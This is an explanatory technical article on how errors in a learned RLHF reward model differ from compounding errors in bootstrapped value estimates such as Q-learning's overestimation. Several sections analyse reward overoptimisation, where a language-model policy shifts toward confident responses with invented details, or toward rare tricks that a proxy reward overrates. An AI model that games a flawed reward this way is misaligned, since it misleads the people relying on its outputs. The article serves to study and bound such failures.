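# Errors in a learned reward and errors compounded through bootstrapped value targets

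## How does an error in the reward differ from an error in a value estimate?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards whatever behaviour earned more. Most such programs also keep value estimates, which are predictions of how much reward is still to come. Either can be wrong. Q-learning, a classic algorithm from 1989, is known for overestimating value, and it passes the excess back from each step of a task to the step before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, the reward itself can be wrong because it is a learned guess at what people prefer. A language model usually receives that reward only once, when its response is complete.

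### Rewards, returns and values

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). After the action at step t comes a reward r_t. The return is the sum of rewards from that step to the end:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

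The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the policy would collect from s onwards. Q(s,a) is the average return from s if the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after that. The correct value therefore depends on both the policy and the reward.

A learner that estimates values from experience needs a target to train its estimate towards. It can wait until the task ends and use the return it received, G_t, which is called the Monte Carlo target. Or it can take one step and use r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), where its current estimate, V, replaces the rest of the return. Training an estimate on another estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

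The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with a drive home. On leaving the highway, a driver predicts 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver predicts another 10. The drive from the highway exit takes 23 minutes, which is the Monte Carlo target for the prediction made at the exit. The bootstrapped target is 20 minutes, the 10 already driven plus the 10 still predicted. The prediction made behind the truck was 3 minutes too low, since 13 minutes remained, and bootstrapping copied that error into the target for the earlier prediction. In exchange, bootstrapping lets the driver learn before reaching home.

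Q-learning bootstraps on action values. Its target is

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. On the last step of a task the Q term is zero and only the reward remains. On every other step the target contains an estimate, and specifically the largest of several estimates, which tends to be too high even when each one is right on average (maximisation bias).

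### RLHF in outline

RLHF exists because nobody can write down a good reward function for many of the things people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which infers the objective from comparisons between behaviours. Two groups introduced that approach independently in 2011. The survey also notes that learning the reward separately from the policy lets engineers test the reward model in isolation.

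For language models the usual recipe begins with ordinary fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations. People then compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Nearly all such models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

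Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a comparison.

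The last stage is reinforcement learning against the reward model's score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) rebuilds the whole pipeline for summarising Reddit posts and takes the score only at the token that marks the end of the response. In one example, the reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the last visible token and 0.65 at the end marker, and only the 0.65 is used as the score. The preference loss compares only end-marker scores, so the earlier outputs are by-products.

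A penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, keeps the policy near its starting point. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) applies the score only to the last token but penalizes every token by β times the log-ratio between its probability under the current policy and under the initial one, with β = 0.05 as the standard setting. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) observes that with no discounting and one final score, the return is the same from every point in the response. This holds only when the KL penalties are left out.

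The classic recipe uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less, while limiting the size of each step. The expected reward comes from the value head, or critic, which predicts the final reward from a partly written response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the critic was a separate network as large as the policy and started from the reward model's parameters. *T1* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, still uses a full-size critic. Many other teams have replaced the critic with methods such as RLOO and GRPO, which estimate the expected reward by averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

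*Le Critique* (2026) distinguishes between using a critic as a baseline, which is subtracted from the return to make updates less noisy, and using it as a source of bootstrapped targets. RLHF does not require bootstrapping. For example, the PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trains the value head on the sum of rewards received, a pure Monte Carlo target. Other implementations mix in the critic's own predictions through generalised advantage estimation (GAE).

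### Splitting the critic's error

The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. Experimenters check it against a gold reward, which the experiment treats as the truth and which often comes from another reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set-up from Gao and colleagues in which a large gold model labels the preference pairs that train a smaller proxy model. The reward error of a response is its proxy reward minus its gold reward.

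Now take a half-written response s and the current policy. Let V̂(s) be the critic's prediction, V_proxy(s) the policy's true expected return under the proxy reward, and V_gold(s) the same under the gold reward. Then

V̂(s) − V_gold(s) = [V̂(s) − V_proxy(s)] + [V_proxy(s) − V_gold(s)]

This is only arithmetic, since V_proxy(s) goes in once with each sign. But the brackets have different causes. V̂(s) − V_proxy(s) is the value error: the critic has mispredicted the reward it was trained on, perhaps because it saw too few responses or bootstrapped from its own mistakes. V_proxy(s) − V_gold(s) is the reward error carried by the policy. It equals the average reward error over all the endings the policy might go on to write, and the critic appears nowhere in it. (If both returns include the same KL penalties, those cancel.)

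Suppose the policy has half-written a summary and will finish it in one of two ways. It writes ending A, which is confident and contains an invented detail, with probability 0.8, and ending B, which is plain and accurate, with probability 0.2. The reward model scores A at 3 and B at 1, while the gold reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. Ignoring the KL penalty, the value of the half-written summary is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 under the reward model and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 under the gold reward.

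A perfect critic predicts 2.6, which has zero value error but is 1.4 above the expected gold reward. PPO uses the advantage, here the score minus the prediction, which is +0.4 for A and −1.6 for B. Training therefore makes A, with its invented detail, more common. Once the policy writes only A, the reward error carried into a perfect critic's prediction has risen from 1.4 to 2. It rose because the policy moved to where the reward error was largest, not because any score in the reward model changed.

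In the next case, the policy is the same but the reward model is perfect, so A scores 1 and B scores 2. The true value is 1.2, but the critic predicts 2.2, a value error of +1. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) explains that an error of e in the prediction shifts the estimated advantage by −e. A's estimated advantage is now −1.2 and B's is −0.2, so even the better ending gets a negative advantage whenever the policy writes it.

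On average, the critic's error is less harmful than the bad reward model. In a choice between two endings, the average push on B's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 0.8 × 0.2 × (advantage of B − advantage of A). The critic's prediction is part of both advantages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

| Case | Critic predicts | Value error | Carried reward error | Total error | Average push on B |
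|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward model, perfect critic | 2.6 | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | −0.32 |
| Perfect reward model, wrong critic | 2.2 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.16 |
| Wrong reward model, critic matches gold value | 1.2 | −1.4 | +1.4 | 0 | −0.32 |

With a perfect reward model and a perfect critic, the push would also be +0.16. Lambert gives the general rule that subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. A wrong baseline still adds noise, which can matter a good deal in small batches. The rule applies only when the critic acts as a baseline, not when its predictions replace part of the return.

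A small total error is not evidence that training is going well. In the last row of the table, the two errors cancel and the critic's estimate matches the gold value exactly, but the policy still moves away from the better ending at the same rate because it trains on the proxy's scores.

Because of the same subtraction, a reward error matters only if it changes the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on differences, nor the push on B. A reward model that scores every response two points too high therefore does no harm to the policy's choice among them, but one that scores only responses with invented details two points too high does. This also means that the size of a reward error is meaningful only after the experimenter has put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale.

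The two errors also respond differently to more training. In the usual arrangement, described in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reward model stays fixed while the critic trains again after each batch of responses. New responses and their scores can correct a value error, although *TPPO* (2026) notes that the correct value changes with every policy update. Nothing in this loop can correct a reward error, because no gold reward enters it. The policy also keeps producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) warns that the reward model may score poor ones highly.

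Measuring a value error takes only computation. An experimenter can stop a response partway, sample many continuations from the current policy, and compare their average proxy reward with the critic's prediction. *TPPO* does this at selected points, though some sampling noise remains. Measuring a reward error requires a gold reward, and human judgement is a noisy one. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy. Gao and colleagues replace the human labellers with a synthetic gold model. With such a model, the gap between the optimised policy's proxy and gold scores is the carried reward error at the start of the response, averaged over prompts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this gap as the measure of overoptimisation.

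Papers do not always distinguish the two errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) starts from a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar responses and describes the outcome as severe overestimation in the value function. That description is fair if the values are measured against the gold reward. But a critic that predicts the proxy reward perfectly can still overestimate in this sense, and a better critic would not remove the error.

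In Q-learning, every target except the last depends on a later estimate, so an error near the end of a task can spread back to the beginning and accumulate more error along the way. Does error also accumulate when a fixed reward model scores a response once? And where PPO's value head does bootstrap, how much does its error add to the damage that a wrong reward model would do anyway?

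## Why does Q-learning overestimate, and why does the error grow over timesteps?

Q-learning's overestimation can arise and grow even when every reward is correct. It starts with maximisation bias and grows through bootstrapping. Each inflated maximum goes into the training target for the previous timestep, where the learner takes another maximum and adds to the overestimate.

### The largest of several noisy estimates

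Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 only when both estimates are too low. The maximum therefore overstates the value of the best action by 0.5 on average.

The same argument works for any kind of noise. Write Q̂(a) for the noisy estimate of action a, and E for the average over the noise. The maximum is never smaller than any single estimate, so its average cannot be smaller than the average of any single estimate, including the one with the highest average:

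E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(a)]

By Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum of noisy action-value estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. If the estimates are right on average, the maximum of their expected values is the value of the best action, which Q-learning is meant to estimate. Q-learning takes the maximum of the noisy estimates instead, so on average it overestimates unless the noise never changes which action has the highest estimate.

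Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the excess can be. They considered m equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The average excess is then

ε(m−1)/(m+1)

before the learner multiplies it by the discount factor γ. The formula follows from the spacing of random points. The m errors divide an interval of length 2ε into m+1 gaps, which have the same average length, so the highest error lies on average one gap, or 2ε/(m+1), below the top. With two actions the excess is 0.33ε, with four it is 0.6ε, and with ten it is 0.82ε.

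Overestimation is greatest when all actions are equally good. If the best action's value exceeds every other by more than 2ε, no error can make another action look better, and the overestimation is zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, than in board games, where few moves are good.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If every action had the same error, the maximum would have that error too, and it would still be right on average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) gave a lower bound that does not require independence. They again took m actions of equal value, and assumed that the actions' errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C > 0. The maximum is then too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For instance, if three of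 four estimates are too high by 1/3 and the fourth is too low by 1, the errors sum to zero and C is 1/3. The maximum is too high by 1/3, which equals the bound.

The errors don't have to come from randomness in the task. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to noise-free values for ten actions, using a different set of sample points for each action. All ten actions had the same true value, but the fitted curves differed between the sample points, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sample, produced larger errors between the samples and more overestimation.

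### How the excess grows

Let κ be the excess that a single maximum adds, and let B_h be the average excess in the maximum at a state with h decisions left. At the last decision the target contains only the reward, but the learner's estimates are still noisy, so B₁ = κ. One decision earlier, every target contains γ times that inflated maximum, which raises all the estimates by γκ on average. Taking the maximum of those estimates adds another κ. In general,

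B_h = κ + γB_{h−1}

and so, H decisions from the end,

B_H = κ(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^{H−1}) = κ(1−γ^H)/(1−γ)

Without discounting (γ = 1), this is simply Hκ.

With four equally good actions and ε = 1, κ is 0.6. Ten decisions from the end, the bias is 6.0 without discounting and about 3.9 with γ = 0.9, although no step adds an error larger than 1.

| Decisions left | Bias at γ = 0.9 | Bias at γ = 0.99 | Bias at γ = 1 |
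|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 60.0 | 600.0 |

Discounting limits the bias to κ/(1−γ). With no discounting, the bias grows without limit as the task gets longer.

The calculation assumes that all four actions are equally good at every step, and that their errors are independent of one another and of the errors at later steps. It also assumes that the inherited excess raises every action's estimate equally. In a real task, one action is sometimes much better than the others, which makes κ close to zero at that step. The table therefore illustrates a mechanism but does not predict any particular learner's bias.

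The direction of the bias is more general than its size. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021) proves that, for Q-learning with a table of values, if the initial errors average zero, the expected error is not negative at any later update. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate upper limits for positive and negative errors, and the limit for positive errors shrinks more slowly. Because these are only upper limits, an individual run need not follow the pattern.

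Bootstrapping accumulates errors even without taking a maximum, but the total grows more slowly if some errors are positive and others negative. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026), the error at the start of a chain is the sum of the errors at every step, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over 100 steps, such errors add up to about 10 times the size of a single error, while the same overestimate at every step adds up to 100 times its size.

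If the number of bootstrapped steps causes the growth, using fewer of them should help. Thrun and Schwartz suggested putting more received rewards and fewer estimates into the target. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), the accumulated error scales with 1/(1−γ^h) instead of 1/(1−γ) when each target covers h steps of received rewards before it uses an estimate. At γ = 0.99 and h = 5, that factor drops from 100 to about 20. But longer targets introduce a second bias when the learner trains on old data, because their rewards come from the recorded actions, which may be worse than the ones the learner would now choose. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* finds that this bias increases with h.

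### Testing the maximum and the discount

Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the maximum directly in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*. Their task started in one state, moved to one of two second states and then ended, so it was small enough to keep every value in a table. Before computing each target, they added random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 to the next state's values. One learner used the maximum of the noisy values, and the other used their average, weighted by how often its policy would choose each action.

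The learner that used the maximum settled on values that were too high, while the noise had little effect on the learner that used the average. The bias grew when Omura and colleagues increased the noise and shrank when they widened the gap between the rewards for the final actions, as Thrun and Schwartz's analysis predicts. At the two states in the second step, the next action ended the task, so the targets contained only rewards. The noise had no effect at these states, and both learners arrived at the same values.

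However, values learned with the average approached the correct ones more slowly, because the policy has to improve before an estimate can move towards the value of the best policy. With a maximum, the estimate can do this at once.

Q-learning overestimated more at a higher discount factor in an experiment from *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022). The learner was trained on a three-by-three grid where every step before the goal gave a random reward of either −12 or +10. At γ = 0.95, the best policy's value from the start was about 0.36, but the learner's estimate was 14.43 too high. At γ = 0.6, the estimate was only 1.25 too high.

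They also used a neural network instead of a table on CartPole, a task in which the learner balances a pole on a cart. The excess was 1,459.3 at γ = 0.999 and 3.47 at γ = 0.97. Some of that drop is a change of scale, because a lower discount factor also reduces the true value, here from about 181 to 34. But the excess also fell relative to the true value, from about eight times it to about a tenth of it. The agent balanced the pole equally well with either setting.

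This drop is much larger than the recursion predicts with a fixed κ. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.97 reduces the ceiling, κ/(1−γ), by a factor of 30, but the measured excess fell by a factor of 420. The excess added at each step was probably also larger at γ = 0.999, perhaps because the network's errors grew along with its values.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured overestimation on a larger scale in DQN (deep Q-network), a version of Q-learning that had reached human-level scores on many Atari games. Every few hours of training, they averaged the network's value estimates over 125,000 steps of play. They compared these averages with the discounted rewards that the trained policy collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. The games were deterministic, so randomness in the environment was not the cause.

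They then changed only the target, so that one copy of the network chose the next action and an older copy estimated its value. When the first copy overestimates an action's value, the older copy is less likely to overestimate it too. The estimates moved much closer to the rewards the policy collected, which is good evidence that taking the maximum had caused much of the overestimation.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) examines the number of bootstrapped steps instead. It compares DQN with one-step targets to DQN with targets that include several steps of received rewards. The one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. A bigger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all, which suggests that the long chain of targets caused the errors, rather than a network too small to represent the true values.

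### What neural networks add

Training a neural network on one state also changes its predictions for similar states, whereas changing one value in a table leaves the others as they were. The next state in a game is usually very similar to the current one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe how this can turn into a loop. Suppose action a in state s earns a positive reward. Training raises Q(s,a), and because the network processes s and the next state s′ in similar ways, it raises Q(s′,a) too. Action a is now more likely to have the highest estimate at s′, and when it does, the maximum selects it and the next target for Q(s,a) is higher again. Each new target adds the correct reward to an estimate that the same reward has already raised.

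In the simplest case, where the learner keeps training on one transition with reward r and the maximum always selects the same action, the loop makes Q(s,a) converge to r/(1−γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, even if the reward can be collected only once.

As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the highest-valued action at the next state was the action the agent had just taken. In the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, the two matched unusually often throughout training. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because *Alien* is a maze game in which continuing in the same direction is often the right move. A learner with accurate values would also show many matches.

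### Exploding values with accurate rewards

In the experiments so far, values rose above what the rewards justify, but in a complicated system it can be hard to tell whether the values or the rewards are wrong. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) investigated a case in which most researchers had blamed the wrong one.

The methods in the study train simulated robots on a fixed set of recorded data. A network called the dynamics model learns to predict the next state and the reward after each action, and the agent then practises inside this model. Because the model's mistakes build up over time, each practice run (a rollout) starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps, one or five in the main experiments. When value estimates exploded, researchers usually assumed that the agent had found places where the model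 wrongly predicted high rewards. Most methods therefore subtracted a penalty wherever the model's predictions seemed uncertain.

Scores fell with a perfect model, which should have solved the problem if that explanation were right. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true environment and left everything else the same. The penalties became zero because a perfect model has no uncertainty. MOBILE, then one of the strongest methods, dropped from 87.7 to 7.2 on the Walker2d robot with medium-quality data, and from 106.6 to 17.2 on the Hopper robot. On the HalfCheetah robot, it dropped only from 74.6 to 72.2.

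They traced the failure to the short rollouts. Some states, which they called edge-of-reach states, lie so far from the recorded data that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a rollout. Such a state appears in training as the next state, s′, so its estimated value goes into a target. But the rollout ends there, so the agent never acts from that state, and if the network overrates it, no target ever corrects the error.

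These methods train a policy to choose actions with high estimated values, because a robot's actions are continuous and an explicit maximum would mean comparing infinitely many. Training the policy this way has much the same effect as taking the maximum. The policy moves towards overrated states, and bootstrapping passes their inflated values back to earlier states. An error of ε at the end of a k-step rollout contributes γ^{k−t}ε to the estimate at step t. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, 96% of the error reaches the estimate at step 1.

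In the standard set-up with a learned model and no penalty, the Q-values passed 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a reward of r on every step for ever is worth 100r, so rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to justify such values. Sims and colleagues compared the average rewards in the model's rollouts with the true ones:

| Robot and data | Reward in the model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
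| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The model's rewards were almost exactly right, and where they were wrong they were slightly too low, so reward error cannot have caused the explosion. Nearly all of the total error was value error.

A smaller experiment showed that the edge-of-reach states were enough to cause the overestimation. The agent moved a point around a plane in rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, using the true rewards and dynamics. Performance improved for about the first 25 passes of training. The policy then began to move toward places it had not visited, and by about the 160th pass it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The Q-values then grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at only those states, which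 made up 0.4% of the states over training, the agent learned the task.

This separates the two errors unusually cleanly, but in an extreme setting where the agent could never collect the experience that would have corrected its worst estimates. Sims and colleagues also note that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that errors in the model and in the values could both matter in other settings.

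### When overestimation does little harm

An agent that can gather new data can correct its overestimates, because it tends to try an action it overrates, receives less than it expected, and lowers the estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) contrasts this with learning from a fixed dataset, where the agent cannot try the overrated action and its estimated value can rise without limit. The paper's method removes the maximum during training, adds a term that favours the actions in successful recorded episodes, and chooses the highest-valued action only after training. It reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude.

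Trying overrated actions can be useful early in training because it leads the agent to explore more widely. Omura and colleagues found that versions of their algorithm with more overestimation chose more varied actions at the start. But van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this from deliberate exploration, which adds a bonus to actions the agent knows little about. Maximisation bias can also inflate the values of actions the agent has already tried many times.

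As with a reward model's scores, overestimation causes harm only when it differs between the options that the agent has to compare. In the Atari game *Pong*, DQN overestimated slightly and still played optimally.

In Thrun and Schwartz's simple example of this, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. The correct value of the last move is 1, and that of the move before it is γ, so values rise towards the goal and the agent can follow them. If the maximum is too high by c, the agent estimates the value of the earlier move as γ(1+c). When γ is greater than 1/(1+c), this estimate exceeds 1, and being further from the goal looks better than being next to it. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is about 0.067, so this happens when γ is above about 0.94. In their experiments with a simulated robot that had five actions, even the most successful learner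 failed completely at γ = 0.98.

Atari games provide some evidence that overestimation hurts performance. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. With the changed target, the median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. But the score fell from 63% to 21% in *Centipede* and from 7% to 2% in *Asteroids*. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) later reduced overestimation further by training two separate value functions, and beat van Hasselt and colleagues' method on 47 of 57 games. It also made other changes, including to how often the network trained on old data, so the lower bias may not account for all of the gain.

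Other researchers think that overestimation gets too much of the blame and is often a symptom of an unstable network. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) compares remedies on a range of simulated robot tasks. General techniques for stabilising neural networks improved performance more than most methods designed for reinforcement learning. One of these techniques, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside a network, and it reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Pushing the value estimates down often made performance significantly worse in networks that already used such techniques.

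The best correction also seems to depend on the task. In *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024), an algorithm that lowers its value estimates did better on a simulated humanoid, while a more optimistic one did better on the one-legged Hopper.

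## How far can a fixed learned reward mislead when there is only one step?

When a language model receives one score for a whole response, writing the response amounts to a single choice among all the texts it could write. An inflated estimate can't spread to earlier decisions because there are none, so the recursion that drives up Q-learning's values stops after the first maximum. But that one maximum can still do a lot of damage if it is taken over thousands of responses and the reward model is badly wrong about a few of them.

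### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call maximisation bias in a single choice the optimiser's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate and should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected shortfall.

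As in Thrun and Schwartz's analysis of Q-learning, the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The chance of picking the best option is 33% when the true values are equal, and it rises to 73% and then 98% at these two spacings.

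An analyst who repeated a whole study would make new errors, but a fixed reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same response. The randomness comes from the policy, which samples many responses, each with its own fixed error. Sampling more responses therefore gives the optimiser more errors to choose from rather than averaging them out.

Best-of-16, for example, samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose that, across the initial policy's responses to a prompt, the gold reward and the reward error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy reward is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the chosen response's proxy reward averages 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50. Its gold reward averages only 1.25. The other 1.25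 is reward error, so half of the apparent gain is not real. Choosing by gold reward would have gained 1.77 on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Write g for the gold reward and e for the reward error. If the two are independent and normal, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward c is

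E[g | g + e = c] = E[g] + (c − E[g] − E[e]) × Var(g)/(Var(g) + Var(e))

The last fraction is the share of the apparent gain that is real. It is 50% when the variances are equal, 80% when the error has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, and 20% when it has four times as much.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. In the best-of-16 example, it halves every score. The chosen response's score falls to 1.25, which matches its expected gold reward, so the disappointment is gone. However, halving leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-16 still picks the same response. The adjustment improves the choice only if the errors are larger for some responses than for others, because it then cuts the unreliable scores more. Training several reward models is one way to identify the unreliable scores.

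### A ceiling on the reward error

How large can the error get in general? The answer depends on how far the policy has moved from the initial one. Let π₀ be the initial policy, π the optimised policy, and K the KL budget, so that KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K. Two assumptions are needed. The first is that the reward error averages zero under π₀, which a constant shift in the proxy scores can always arrange. The second is that the error is sub-Gaussian under π₀ with parameter σ, meaning that for every number t

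E_π₀[exp(te)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

A normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly, but an error with much heavier tails does not.

The proof uses only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Let q be the policy that reweights each response of π₀ by exp(te), and let Z = E_π₀[exp(te)] be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the divergence of π from q gives

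0 ≤ KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π₀) − t E_π[e] + ln Z

Since KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K and ln Z ≤ t²σ²/2, it follows that for every positive t

E_π[e] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, and there it equals σ√(2K). So the average reward error of the optimised policy is at most

σ√(2K)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for the reward itself. The proof assumes nothing else about the function, so it also applies to the reward error.

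To compare the ceiling with the best-of-16 example, one needs the KL divergence of best-of-n. The usual formula is

K = ln n − (n−1)/n

which for n = 16 gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats. With σ = 1, the ceiling is √(2 × 1.84) ≈ 1.92, and the actual error of 1.25 is below it.

| n | K (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reward error | Ceiling on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
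| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

The error stays below the ceiling because best-of-n selects on the proxy reward rather than on the error, so it uses part of the KL budget to find responses that really are better. If the error were normal, a policy that maximized only the error could reach the ceiling exactly, as q does. In this example, a policy that reweights responses by their proxy reward reaches √K, which is 71% of the ceiling.

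The formula for K is exact when the scores vary continuously, as they do here. Otherwise it can be too high, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For example, if a model has only two possible outputs and produces each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long responses, each of which is very improbable, as long as n is not too large.

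The ceiling does not depend on the number of timesteps, a discount factor or a critic. It applies to best-of-n, PPO and any other method that stays within the budget. It grows only with the square root of K, and going from 16 samples to 1,000 less than doubles the error in the table.

The ceiling's weak point is σ, which ordinary samples may not reveal. If one in a million of the initial policy's responses contains a trick that earns a reward error of 20, the trick alone gives the error a standard deviation of just 0.02, and an engineer who checked ten thousand responses would probably never see it. But a policy that writes only such responses has an average error of 20, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats. For the ceiling to hold, σ must be at least 20/√(2 × 13.8) ≈ 3.8.

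A ceiling of the same form applies to the optimiser's curse in data analysis. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that the bias of a selected estimate is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the values of the estimates. This mutual information measures how much the noise influenced the choice. In the example of three worthless options, I is ln 3, so the ceiling is 1.48, while the actual disappointment is 0.85. If the analyst fixes the choice before looking at the data, I is 0 and there is no bias.

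### What can make the gold reward fall

In the table, the gold reward rises with every increase in n because the fraction in the regressional formula is always positive. If gold rewards and errors are independent and normal, harder optimisation makes the proxy reward more misleading but never makes the responses worse. A fall in the gold reward therefore means that one of these assumptions has failed.

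The errors might have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extremely large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy and no more gold reward than it had.

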